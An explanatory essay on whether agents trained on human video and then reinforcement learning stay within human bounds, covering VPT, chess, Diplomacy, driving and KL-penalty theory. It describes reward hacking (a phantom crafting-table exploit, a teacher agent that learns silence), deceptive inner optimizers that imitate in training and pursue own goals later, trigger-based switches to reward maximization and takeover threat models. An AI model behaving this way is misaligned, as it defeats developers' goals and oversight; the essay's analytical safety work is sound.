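In the clearest measured case of harm by a video-trained agent, the agent seems to have mistaken a villager for a tree. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied a version of VPT trained further with reinforcement learning to craft a diamond pickaxe. They suspected that it recognized trees by superficial features. When villagers in brown clothes stood under leaves, the agent sometimes attacked them, but they ran off and it stopped attacking. The researchers then penned a villager in with invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above its head. In roughly 30%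 of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

This could happen even if no player in the videos ever attacked a villager. The agent was applying a harmless habit, chopping trees, to the wrong object. The scene is contrived, and the reward for collecting logs may have made the agent more likely to chop anything resembling a trunk, so the figure doesn't measure how often a purely cloned policy would do the same. Still, the result shows that an agent can leave human bounds without copying cruel behavior from anyone.

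Cohen and Hutter's second step has a more basic weakness. Nobody has ever been able to take total control of humanity, so people may have refrained more from lack of means than from restraint. Some people probably would subjugate everyone else if they had unlimited power.

Defenders can reply that subjugation isn't extinction, since even a tyrant wants subjects. That seems right about most people, but it doesn't rule out permanent tyranny. They can also say that an imitator wouldn't acquire such power overnight, and that many other imitators and people would stand in its way. This second reply relies on limits to the agent's abilities and has little to do with how it would choose to behave, so it fails if imitators turn out to be far more capable than the people they imitate.

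### Predicting people who have goals

People pursue goals, so a network that predicts their behavior well probably has to represent those goals and compute how to reach them. Several of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter rebut start from this premise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that a model able to simulate a person's planning must contain a part that can plan. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the argument, that part then determines that controlling humans best achieves its ends. They reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of what the actions do, and that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. A network that predicts a factory manager's emails may well compute the manager's plan for the factory, but it has no further plan of its own to execute.

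A computer executes the output of a behavior prior, but that output is a prediction of what the person would do next, including the person's laziness and mistakes. Evidence from chess supports Cohen and Hutter. Maia-2 played the blunders it predicted weak players would make, even in positions it could already solve, though a little retraining brought out that ability.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, worries that an imitator could learn to do a task as well as possible rather than as a person would, because the first rule is often simpler and learning algorithms tend to favor simple rules. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that a rule under which people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few is more complicated than one under which they always act like people. They add that no person has ever planned optimally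 in the dangerous sense, which would include seizing control of the world to ensure success.

The argument that imitation keeps an agent within human bounds is more convincing for extreme actions, such as taking over the world, than for small departures from human conduct. Suppose every recorded player crosses open ground by the shortest path. The rules "take the shortest path" and "walk as people walk" fit these recordings equally well, and they differ only when a villager's crops are in the way. Training can distinguish the two rules if some of the videos show players walking around crops. Otherwise, the agent may trample the crops.

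Cohen and Hutter give the most space to an argument they adapt from Evan Hubinger and coauthors (2019), whose examples concerned reinforcement learning. Part of the network might have a goal of its own, predict people accurately during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue the goal once the system is in use. They have two replies:

- To scheme in this way, that part would have to believe that its choices affect a world that carries on after the current training step. In imitation training it never observes such an effect, so a simpler belief, that its choices affect only the computation it belongs to, fits everything it has seen.
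- During training, its only useful work is to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant "yes" would do that job equally well, so training should gradually put those weights to better use.

They concede that the second reply depends on the network's architecture and isn't conclusive. The first reply applies particularly well to web video, because the next frame of a recording never depends on what the policy predicted. That reply no longer applies once an agent practices in a live environment and trains on the results.

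In Gwern Branwen's scenario, a text model comes to treat its own output as the story of an AI that takes over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author can describe a takeover but can't write down steps that would really achieve one, so an imitator of that author couldn't either. Their reply also works only if imitation limits skill.

### Better than every demonstrator

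Researchers have often assumed that imitation keeps an agent within human bounds. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that superhuman results typically come from carrying out human actions faster and more reliably. *Conditioning Predictive Models* finds no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the people imitated. A model asked to predict people who don't exist yet might go further, but not beyond what some conceivable human could do. For example, a user might ask Maia-3 for the moves of a player rated 4,000.

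Reliability alone can take an imitator past all of its demonstrators. Imagine three chess players, one who knows openings, one who knows tactics and one who knows endgames. Each always finds the best move in their own specialty and otherwise picks at random among ten legal moves. If the three kinds of position are equally common, each player finds the best move in

(1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 40%

of positions. A policy cloned from all three gives the best move a probability of 0.4 in every position, and each of the nine others about 0.067. If it samples its moves from these probabilities, it also scores 40%. If it always plays the most probable move, it scores 100%. The specialist's vote goes to the best move, while the other two scatter theirs.

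Developers can move gradually between sampling and voting with a temperature τ, which changes each probability to

π_τ(a) ∝ π(a)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1, the policy is unchanged. At τ = 0.5, the probability of the best move rises from 40% to 80%, and near τ = 0 the policy always picks that move.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that when every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the move in each position, a policy that samples at temperature 1 (τ = 1) can't beat the best of them. They then trained models on chess games from Lichess, using only the text of the moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. One model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000, and another on games by players rated up to 1,300. With the temperature near zero, both played at around 1,500.

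Most of the gain came from a few positions where a blunder would have been serious. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' choices varied less, which left fewer errors to cancel out. Their measurements of common positions fit this explanation. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

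People's errors cancel out only if they make different ones. If 60% of players fall into the same trap and 40% avoid it, a policy that samples from their behavior avoids it 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common action never does. Always picking the most common action would also turn a bad habit shared by most computer users, such as accepting a license agreement unread, into a fixed rule, but it would suppress rare behavior, including occasional vandalism.

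Unlike chess, Minecraft also lets players wait. If opening the inventory is not the most likely action in any frame, an agent sampling at very low temperature will never craft anything. Voting may therefore help less in video-trained agents than it did in chess.

The chess results show that an imitator can be more skilled than anyone it learned from while still acting as they might. At low temperature, the model beats every player in its data by choosing moves that many of them would choose. But thousands of copies of an office worker who never tires and rarely makes mistakes could achieve things that no person has, even if a person might have made every click. No individual has ever taken control of humanity, but that is weak evidence about what so many copies could do together.

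### Pan: human video without imitation

All of this assumes that the training objective is imitation. *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model*, released by the robotics company Pantograph in July 2026, shows that a developer can use the same videos for a different objective. Its largest model, Pan, has four billion weights and can fight monsters, search for particular objects, cross difficult terrain and build simple structures. A user gives Pan a picture of the desired result, such as a small tower or a wooden floor, and it can pursue goals it wasn't specifically trained on.

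Pantograph treats internet video as reinforcement learning data with the actions and rewards missing. To replace the reward, it uses a later frame of a video as the goal for the earlier part. A player who set out to find a cave and ended up in a swamp counts as having succeeded at reaching the swamp. From such examples, a model can learn a value function without knowing any actions. This function estimates roughly how likely the player is to reach a given goal from the current frame. A smaller dataset with recorded actions then turns what the model has learned into an agent.

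STEVE-1 also takes its goals from later in the recording, but it learns to predict what people did on the way there. A value function makes a different kind of choice possible. Suppose 95% of players climb a ruined tower by the stairs, and 30% of them reach the top, while 5% stack blocks under their feet, and 90% of them reach it. Among the players who got to the top, the share who stacked blocks is

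(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 14%.

An agent that imitates successful players stacks blocks 14% of the time, while one that picks the action with the highest value stacks them every time.

Pantograph wants its models to depart from human behavior. It says that reinforcement learning is interesting partly because it can produce superhuman models, and that applying it to video at scale might produce models that are superhuman in many areas at once. Developers usually add goals in a later stage of training, but Pantograph builds them into pretraining, so there may never be a purely imitative version of the model to fall back on.

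Cohen and Hutter's argument gives no assurance about an agent that chooses actions by their value, even if every frame it trained on shows a person. Suppose the goal is a picture of a wooden floor and the nearest planks are in a neighbor's wall. An imitator will take them about as often as people do, but an agent that chooses by value will take them whenever that makes it more likely to reach the pictured scene. It might also match the picture without doing what the user wanted, for example by walking to somebody else's tower instead of building one.

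## What does reinforcement learning do to the prior?

A policy cloned from Minecraft videos rarely makes a pickaxe, because people in most of the videos spend most of their time doing other things. Developers can train the policy further with reinforcement learning to make pickaxes more often, and they often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to limit how far the policy moves from the cloned one.

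### The objective and its solution

Take a single decision. If π₀ is the prior, r(a) the reward for action a and β the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π₀).

The best policy is the prior reweighted by the reward,

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective shows why:

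J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The policy affects only the last term, which is zero when π = π* and lowers J otherwise. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a policy of this form to play the board game Diplomacy.

Suppose people take some action once in 1,000 times, and it earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the action's weight by e², or about 7, and its probability rises to 0.7%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability rises to 96%. Under the same kind of penalty, the agent can therefore stay close to the prior or adopt a rare action as its normal behavior, depending on how large β is relative to the reward.

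Actions with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the prior. If players turn left around a boulder twice as often as right, and both ways lead to the same reward, the agent also turns left twice as often. Human habits therefore survive when they don't affect the reward. But in a longer task, r(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after the action, minus later penalties, and most habits affect that. For example, stopping to look at the view takes time the agent could spend mining.

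### Training VPT to make a diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues gave VPT's agents ten minutes in a new Minecraft world and rewarded them for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A full set of any of the eight wooden and stone items, such as planks or a furnace, earned 1 point. Coal and torches earned 2 points per set, and iron ore, iron ingots and an iron pickaxe earned 4. Items needed in bulk split their set's points equally, so each of the first eight logs earned 1/8 point. Every diamond earned 8/3 points and every diamond pickaxe earned 8, without limit.

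Each training run lasted about 1.3 million games, or roughly 217,000 hours of play. That is three times as much as the 70,000 hours of video behind the prior. To save computing, the team used a version of VPT with about 248 million weights, half the size of the main policy. They compared four runs:

| Starting policy | KL penalty | What the agent learned to get |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | Occasional sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
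| Foundation model, cloned from all the web video | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Early-game model, cloned further on the opening minutes of games | Yes | Every item, including the diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | None | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The early-game model with the penalty earned about 25 points per game, compared with about 13 for the foundation model. The next table compares the early-game model's success rates with those of people who had the same goal and ten-minute limit.

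| Item | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent was better than people at the earlier items and much worse at the last one, the diamond pickaxe. About four in five people who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, while the agent made it in about one in eight of the games where it found a diamond.

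The prior helped partly because the reward could mislead an agent. Once an agent has made a wooden pickaxe, it can collect stone fastest by digging straight down and leaving the crafting table behind. But it needs a table again to make a stone pickaxe, so a good player picks the table up first. An agent that gets this habit from the prior can reach the later reward without discovering why the habit helps.

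The agent trained without a penalty stopped improving after about 100,000 games. It could make only the four items that the early-game model already made before reinforcement learning. However, the penalty wasn't the only difference between the runs. Baker and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate for the agent without a penalty, because at the standard rate it didn't even learn to collect logs. They ran each version only once.

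### A penalty against forgetting

Baker and colleagues added the penalty to stop the agent from losing skills before they became useful. The foundation model had trained on videos of people smelting iron, so it might have had some ability to smelt. But an agent can't smelt until it has ore, fuel and a furnace, and no reward maintains the skill while it learns to get them.

The penalty also replaced a bonus for random behavior that is commonly used to keep an agent exploring. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, the penalty leads it to imitate people instead of pressing random keys.

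VPT's penalty puts the prior first,

ρ KL(π₀‖π),

whereas the objective above puts the agent first. Putting the prior first suits the purpose of preserving skills, but it does much less to keep the agent from doing things that people don't do.

The single decision from before shows how much this matters. For an action with prior probability 0.001 and reward 1, an agent-first penalty with a coefficient of 0.2 raises the probability to 13%. A prior-first penalty with the same coefficient raises it to 80%. If people never take the action at all, the agent-first penalty keeps its probability at zero, while the prior-first penalty still allows 80%. To see this, let m be the probability of the new action. If the agent shrinks all its other actions in proportion, the objective is

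m + ρ ln(1 − m),

which is highest at m = 1 − ρ. These numbers don't apply directly to VPT, where rewards are spread over thousands of actions, but the difference between the two directions does.

VPT's penalty also shrank during training. Its coefficient ρ started at 0.2 and fell by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 iterations, ending near 0.027. Baker and colleagues found that a high coefficient kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low one failed to protect its skills. They chose the decay so that the agent could eventually maximize the reward, however different its behavior had to become. They designed the penalty as a temporary support for learning rather than a way to keep the finished agent human-like.

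The team didn't measure whether the finished agent was human-like either. They reported the items it obtained and the rewards it earned, and described some of its techniques, such as exploring caves, returning to its crafting table and burning wooden pickaxes as fuel. A few details suggest that it had moved away from ordinary play. The team rewarded coal, torches and extra logs because they expected a person to find them useful, but the agent rarely burned coal, placed torches or collected the extra logs.

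### The false crafting table

The VPT run that began from the foundation model failed for a stranger reason than forgetting. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among its 26 stories of AI systems that surprised their developers.

In Minecraft's recipe book, a player clicks on an item, the ingredients move into a crafting grid, and the player takes out the finished item. If the player clicks on a recipe and closes the inventory before the grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use this phantom item, and the game doesn't count it as crafted. But the reward function checked whether the agent had obtained the item, so it rewarded the agent for phantom items too.

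The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table without using up any planks or obtaining a table, so it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe or anything that depends on one. The VPT researchers suspect that this was the main reason training directly from the foundation model failed.

The agent that began from the early-game model didn't do this. According to the researchers, people repeatedly make real crafting tables in the opening minutes of games, so this model was more likely to make one properly. Once an agent has used a real table to make tools and mine ore, the trick is a poor choice because it earns a quick reward but forfeits larger ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by, for example, fixing the reward and repeating the run from the foundation model.

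The story also conflicts with the original results. Dharna and colleagues say the agent failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues report that their training run starting from the foundation model reached iron ore, which a player can't mine without a stone pickaxe. The story may describe an earlier run, or an agent that used the trick only some of the time.

The human prior didn't stop the agent from exploiting a mistake in the reward, and it may have made the mistake easier to find. An agent that presses random keys would seldom open the recipe book, click on a recipe and close the inventory at the right moment, but a policy that has learned from people how to use menus does such things regularly. Every step of the exploit is also an ordinary human action, so a penalty on unusual actions would hardly discourage it.

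### How skills disappear

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) explains why an agent loses skills that it will need later. The paper divides a task into situations close to the start, which the agent meets constantly, and situations further on, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones. The same network weights determine what the agent does in both, so training that improves behavior near the start also changes behavior further on. The agent gets no experience there that would correct the change, and it has lost the skill by the time it gets that far.

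This can happen in two ways. The prior may be good at the later part of a task and bad at the beginning, like a robot that can move objects but can't open the drawer that contains them. Or it may be a slightly flawed copy of a demonstrator who is good at everything. In that case, small errors keep the agent near the start, and its later skills decay while it corrects those errors. VPT resembles the second case, since people in the videos could smelt iron but the clone hardly ever got far enough to try.

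The researchers tested the second case on NetHack, a dungeon game that is different every time. Their prior was a clone of a hand-written program, not of people. It scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Plain reinforcement learning made it worse, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty like VPT's doubled its score to more than 10,000.

In one experiment, a robot had to complete four tasks in a row, starting with a policy that could do only the last two. Plain reinforcement learning destroyed those skills and then worked no better than training from scratch. When the robot also kept practicing on earlier training examples, it completed all four tasks 80% of the time.

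A penalty like VPT's compares the agent with the prior only in situations that the agent visits during training, while practice on stored examples also covers situations that it doesn't visit. In NetHack, one branch of the dungeon contains box-pushing puzzles. The agent trained with the penalty struggled to retain its skill at solving them, because it didn't reach any early in training. The agent that practiced on stored examples retained the skill better.

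An agent could lose its restraint in the same way as its skills. If it trains only underground, this kind of penalty does nothing to preserve what the prior learned about how people behave in villages. When it later enters a village, it might behave quite differently from the prior, even though its KL divergence stayed low throughout training. Stored recordings of people in villages would help, but only if the developers knew in advance that villages mattered.

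Recovering a skill doesn't necessarily restore the original behavior. Wołczyk and colleagues' robot relearned how to push an object around a wall, but it did the task in a different way and still gave the original policy's actions a lower probability than before.

### When reinforcement learning forgets less

More recent work is more favorable. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They taught each task both by supervised learning on example answers and by reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning retained far more of their earlier abilities.

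They argue that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does, so among many solutions it tends to find one close to the original model. Supervised examples can move the model to a distant solution that is no better. They illustrate this with a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. If the network already tends to output "4" for even digits, reinforcement learning lets it continue, while supervised labels might force it to output "8".

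In this small network, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot. In the language models, it explained 71%. Forgetting depended on this divergence and not on the training method as such. When Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the set of correct labels closest to the original model, a model trained on them with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

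*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised learning, and attributes this to variety in the starting policy. In simulations with simple bell curves, supervised learning could forget less when the starting policy had one peak, but reinforcement learning was more robust when it had several. A prior cloned from thousands of people should have many peaks, one for each common way of playing.

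The tasks were very different from VPT's, so these results don't necessarily contradict VPT's collapse without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues' models could already do some of the new task, so they earned reward early and needed to change little. VPT's agent trained for billions of frames toward rewards that the prior almost never reached, and over training that long, even small updates can add up to a large change.

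They also measured whether the models could still do their old tasks, not whether they did them in the same way. Other evidence suggests that restraint learned in training can weaken too. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned language models on school math problems, which did not reward unsafe behavior, and then scored the models' safety and helpfulness. Both scores fell as the models moved further from their starting point in KL divergence, although larger models lost less.

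### Robots with a weaker tie to the prior

Robot developers increasingly replace the KL penalty, let it expire or leave it out. In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) set it to zero when they trained a navigation policy with reinforcement learning. They protected the policy's earlier learning by updating only 7% of its weights. In unfamiliar simulated homes, the robot reached its goal 58.7% of the time, up from 52.0%. When they updated the whole network, the average success rate didn't improve and results varied much more between runs. They say removing the penalty helped, but their published comparisons don't include a version with it.

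*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses a pretrained model as a teacher only at the beginning of training. The teacher's influence shrinks as the robot earns more reward, and then ends permanently.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings to tie robots' behavior to human behavior. The robots practiced in simulation while continuing to imitate 20 to 50 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people who steered the real robot. Compared with imitation of real and simulated demonstrations alone, this raised average success on four real tasks from 40% to 64% for one model and from 46% to 66% for another. Drifting far from what people did in the recorded situations raises a robot's imitation loss, but the recordings cover only a few simple tasks.

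Even when a robot keeps imitating demonstrations during reinforcement learning, the behavior it imitates can become less human over time. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), the robot imitates a collection that starts with expert demonstrations. Whenever the robot succeeds at least as quickly as the slowest expert, its own attempt is added to the collection. The robot therefore increasingly imitates itself, and the rule for adding attempts favors speed over resemblance to the experts.

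Dropping imitation too early can make the robot fail. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) tested a policy that began as a clone of expert demonstrations and then trained on reward alone. It rarely succeeded, probably because it stopped finding successful actions once it had strayed from the experts. Continued imitation helped. Developers therefore have practical reasons to keep the agent near the prior early in training and to let it move away later, when the prior limits its performance, but these reasons are unrelated to keeping its behavior within human bounds.

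### A survival agent and a claim about hidden goals

A team of students retrained VPT's diamond-pickaxe agent to stay alive. They rewarded it for surviving, entering new areas and finding new types of landscape, and penalized damage and death. Agents that die at night restart in daylight and get little practice in the dark, so the students started 70% of games at night. They report that the agent learned to explore, avoid monsters and adapt to the time of day. The result is encouraging but hard to judge, because they didn't evaluate the agent thoroughly.

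Two other experiments failed. An agent rewarded only for collecting items gathered many but never learned to eat or build a shelter, and it kept dying. The students also tried to teach VPT to make an iron sword in five phases, each with its own reward. The agent either kept its old behavior or wandered at random.

The students took this resistance as a sign of an inner optimizer, a part of the network that pursues its own goal. They thought VPT had learned the goal of imitating its earlier behavior and was pursuing that instead of the new reward.

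Their evidence doesn't support this. A policy that has learned strong habits will repeat them until training changes its weights enough, whether or not it has a goal. The students describe 10,000 game steps of training per phase in ten parallel games. Even if that means 10,000 steps in each game, the five phases total half a million steps, while VPT's reinforcement learning used 16.8 billion. The agent probably almost never reached the new rewards, so it had little to learn from.

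The reward may also have caused problems. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 points for dying, so it lost as many points in 25 seconds without progress as it did by dying. If death ended the game, an agent that couldn't find the rewards would have scored higher by dying quickly.

Blocking the agent's usual way of doing something would test whether it has a goal or only a habit. An agent with a goal should find another way to the same result, while an agent with only a habit should keep trying the usual way or do something irrelevant. The students didn't run such a test.

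### Diplomacy and driving

Researchers have measured human-likeness after training in areas where agents have to work with people. One is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of a map and nobody can win without cooperating. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

An agent can become very strong at a game like Diplomacy by playing against copies of itself and still play badly with people, because it learns conventions that only its copies share. An earlier agent, DORA, learned without human data and was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone other than itself. Starting from a human prior helped, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that an agent trained this way still drifted away from how people cooperate.

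*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested a penalty that persists while the agent plays. The agent looks ahead to evaluate its moves, and an agent-first KL penalty discourages it from departing from a policy cloned from people. With no penalty, it scored well but predicted human moves poorly. With a coefficient of 0.1, it predicted them as accurately as the cloned policy did and scored much higher against copies of that policy. Even a coefficient of 0.001 improved on no penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

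Bakhtin and colleagues used reinforcement learning with this penalty to train an agent called Diplodocus. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six anonymous humans. The two versions had the highest average scores among players with more than two games, and ranked first and third on a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

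Diplodocus assumes a range of penalties, some of them strong, when it predicts the other players' moves, but uses a weak penalty when it picks its own. Human data therefore help it anticipate and cooperate with people, while its own play can depart further from human behavior. Bakhtin and colleagues also note that earlier agents with similar penalties, including the StarCraft agent AlphaStar, used them mostly to learn faster and explore better, as VPT did, rather than to resemble people.

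The clearest example of reinforcement learning moving a policy away from human behavior when no penalty discourages it comes from driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), simulated cars learned by driving among copies of themselves, with or without a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from human drivers. Both kinds reached their destinations about equally well. The penalty kept the cars' behavior close to the cloned policy, but without it the KL divergence from that policy rose throughout training, because the reward allowed many competent ways to drive and nothing favored the human ones.

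*SPACeR* (2025) likewise argues that rewards for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road encourage safe and efficient driving but don't make it realistic. Its cars also earn a reward at every step for actions that are likely under a model of human driving.

When training penalizes KL divergence directly, a low value is partly guaranteed, so it is weak evidence that the cars drive like real people. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) uses a more independent check. It places the agent in recorded traffic scenes and measures how far its path, steering and acceleration differ from the human driver's. It reports these figures separately from collisions and arrivals, so a car that arrives safely but drives unlike a human isn't mistaken for a human-like one. VPT's contractor recordings would allow a similar comparison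 in Minecraft, at least for the few seconds before the agent's game diverges from the contractor's.

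## Can a KL penalty bound a capable reward-seeking agent?

An agent-first KL penalty makes unusual behavior costly, but a single rare act costs surprisingly little. Suppose people destroy a village in one Minecraft game in a million, and the prior matches this rate exactly. If an agent destroys a village in every game, and otherwise plays as people do in those rare games, its divergence from the prior is

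ln(1/0.000001) = 13.8 nats.

Over a ten-minute game of 12,000 actions, this averages about 0.001 nats per action. A harmless change in playing style can produce a larger divergence. If people hold the attack button in 50% of frames and the agent holds it in 55%, the divergence is 0.005 nats per frame, or 60 nats per game. A low average divergence therefore doesn't rule out one decisive departure from human behavior.

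How often the agent destroys a village despite the KL penalty depends on the reward and the penalty's coefficient β. With β = 0.1, if destroying a village earns 1.4 points and everything else earns nothing, the best policy destroys one in about half of games. If the reward is 2 points, it does so in more than 99% of games.

Developers could instead cap the total divergence, but a cap of 1 nat per game would still let the agent destroy a village in almost 10% of games. A cap of about 0.006 nats would limit this to one game in 1,000, but would leave the agent almost no room to learn anything. The agent needs a cap of 6.9 nats to routinely achieve a success that people have once in 1,000 games, and under that cap it could instead destroy a village in about 55% of games.

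### Close to the imitator, far from the people

These figures assume that the prior gives each act the same probability as people do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show what can go wrong when it is only an approximation. Suppose people never wipe a disk in some situation, but the imitator gives this a probability of 0.001, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then

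KL(people‖imitator) = ln(1/0.999) ≈ 0.001 and KL(agent‖imitator) = 0,

but KL(agent‖people) = ∞.

Behavioral cloning makes the first divergence small and the penalty keeps the second small, but neither limits the third, which is the one that matters for safety.

Even a careful imitator can't predict with certainty what people would do in a new situation, so it has to assign some probability to actions they would never choose. An agent trained for reward can then seek out those actions and take them often.

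### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It predicts what people will do by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the recorded behavior. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), so every extra bit halves the weight. The imitator then shifts weight toward the programs that predict the observed behavior well.

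If no recording shows a clock in 2030, the programs "act like people" and "act like people until the clock shows 2030, then get as much reward as possible" fit the recordings equally well. If the extra instruction takes Δ bits, the second program keeps 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, however many recordings there are. The same instruction can be added to every other program, so when 2030 arrives, the imitator puts at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight on maximizing reward. An agent that switches to maximizing reward at that moment therefore accumulates a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2 nats over the rest of its life.

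The theorem puts the length of the extra instruction at

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes something. The terms are as follows:

- U is the measure the agent maximizes. If this is just the sum of its rewards, the program is very short.
- E is an event that has never happened before, such as the clock showing 2030.
- v is the amount of reward the agent aims for, which can be anything below the best achievable, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The program searches for a policy that beats v and needs the product v ξ to know when to stop. Choosing v well can make this product a simple number.
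- d is a constant for the remaining code, such as the search itself.

If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch would add at most 693 nats to the KL divergence. That averages about 0.01 nats per action over an hour of Minecraft, and far less over a year. The bound doesn't depend on how the demonstrators behaved, so choosing more careful people would not raise it.

The theorem establishes only that the agent can get nearly the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues rely on other work for the claim that a very capable agent would get the most reward by doing something dangerous, such as taking control of the system that issues its rewards. If the highest-reward behavior is harmless, the agent's switch to it is harmless too.

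More data helps only by including simple events that would otherwise be unprecedented. Once the recordings include 2030, a program can no longer use that year as its trigger, but it can use 2040 or the trillionth frame. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, and so more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. This result covers events at any future time, so it doesn't show that a suitable one will happen soon. But they point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

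Some other measures of distance are worse. A cap of 0.01 on total variation distance would let an agent do something people never do in 1% of games, even if the prior matched human behavior perfectly. An agent-first KL penalty would rule this out.

### A teacher who learned to say nothing

To test whether real models behave like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the agent's prior. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward.

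An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because it either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy. So the researchers built the agent so that its total KL divergence over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) stayed within a limit. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

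The agents learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each time. The first few silences used much of the agents' KL budget. Later ones added little KL divergence because Mixtral, given the conversation so far, predicted more silence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agents stayed silent reliably and also switched to single spacing, which made room for more rewards. With 10 nats, they managed to stay silent only some of the time.

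A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents' behavior was further from people's than from Mixtral's, but they judged that frequency rather than measuring it.

Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the untrained Mixtral teacher over the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the total budget halved the budget per token, but empty messages remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Developers who tracked only the average divergence per action would have missed this.

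The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an agent can use a small KL budget to push an imitator into simple behavior that people would rarely show. It doesn't show that maximizing reward is simple enough to require only a small KL divergence. Silence was simple for other reasons, and it was rude rather than dangerous. The experiment used text, but video-trained policies may have the same weakness, since they also tend to repeat what they have just been doing.

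### When the reward is sometimes wildly wrong

A KL penalty can fail even when the prior copies people perfectly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as U = V + X, where V is what the developers really want and X is an error. What matters is how often the error is extremely large. It is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, that is, if

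e^(tx) P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Suppose that when the agent acts like people, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. An agent that gets an error above 1,000 in one game out of 100 raises its average reward by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead gets an error above a million in one game out of 100,000, it gains as much with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By getting even larger errors even less often, it can make its average reward arbitrarily high and its divergence arbitrarily low without doing any more of what the developers want.

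When errors in the reward are light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.
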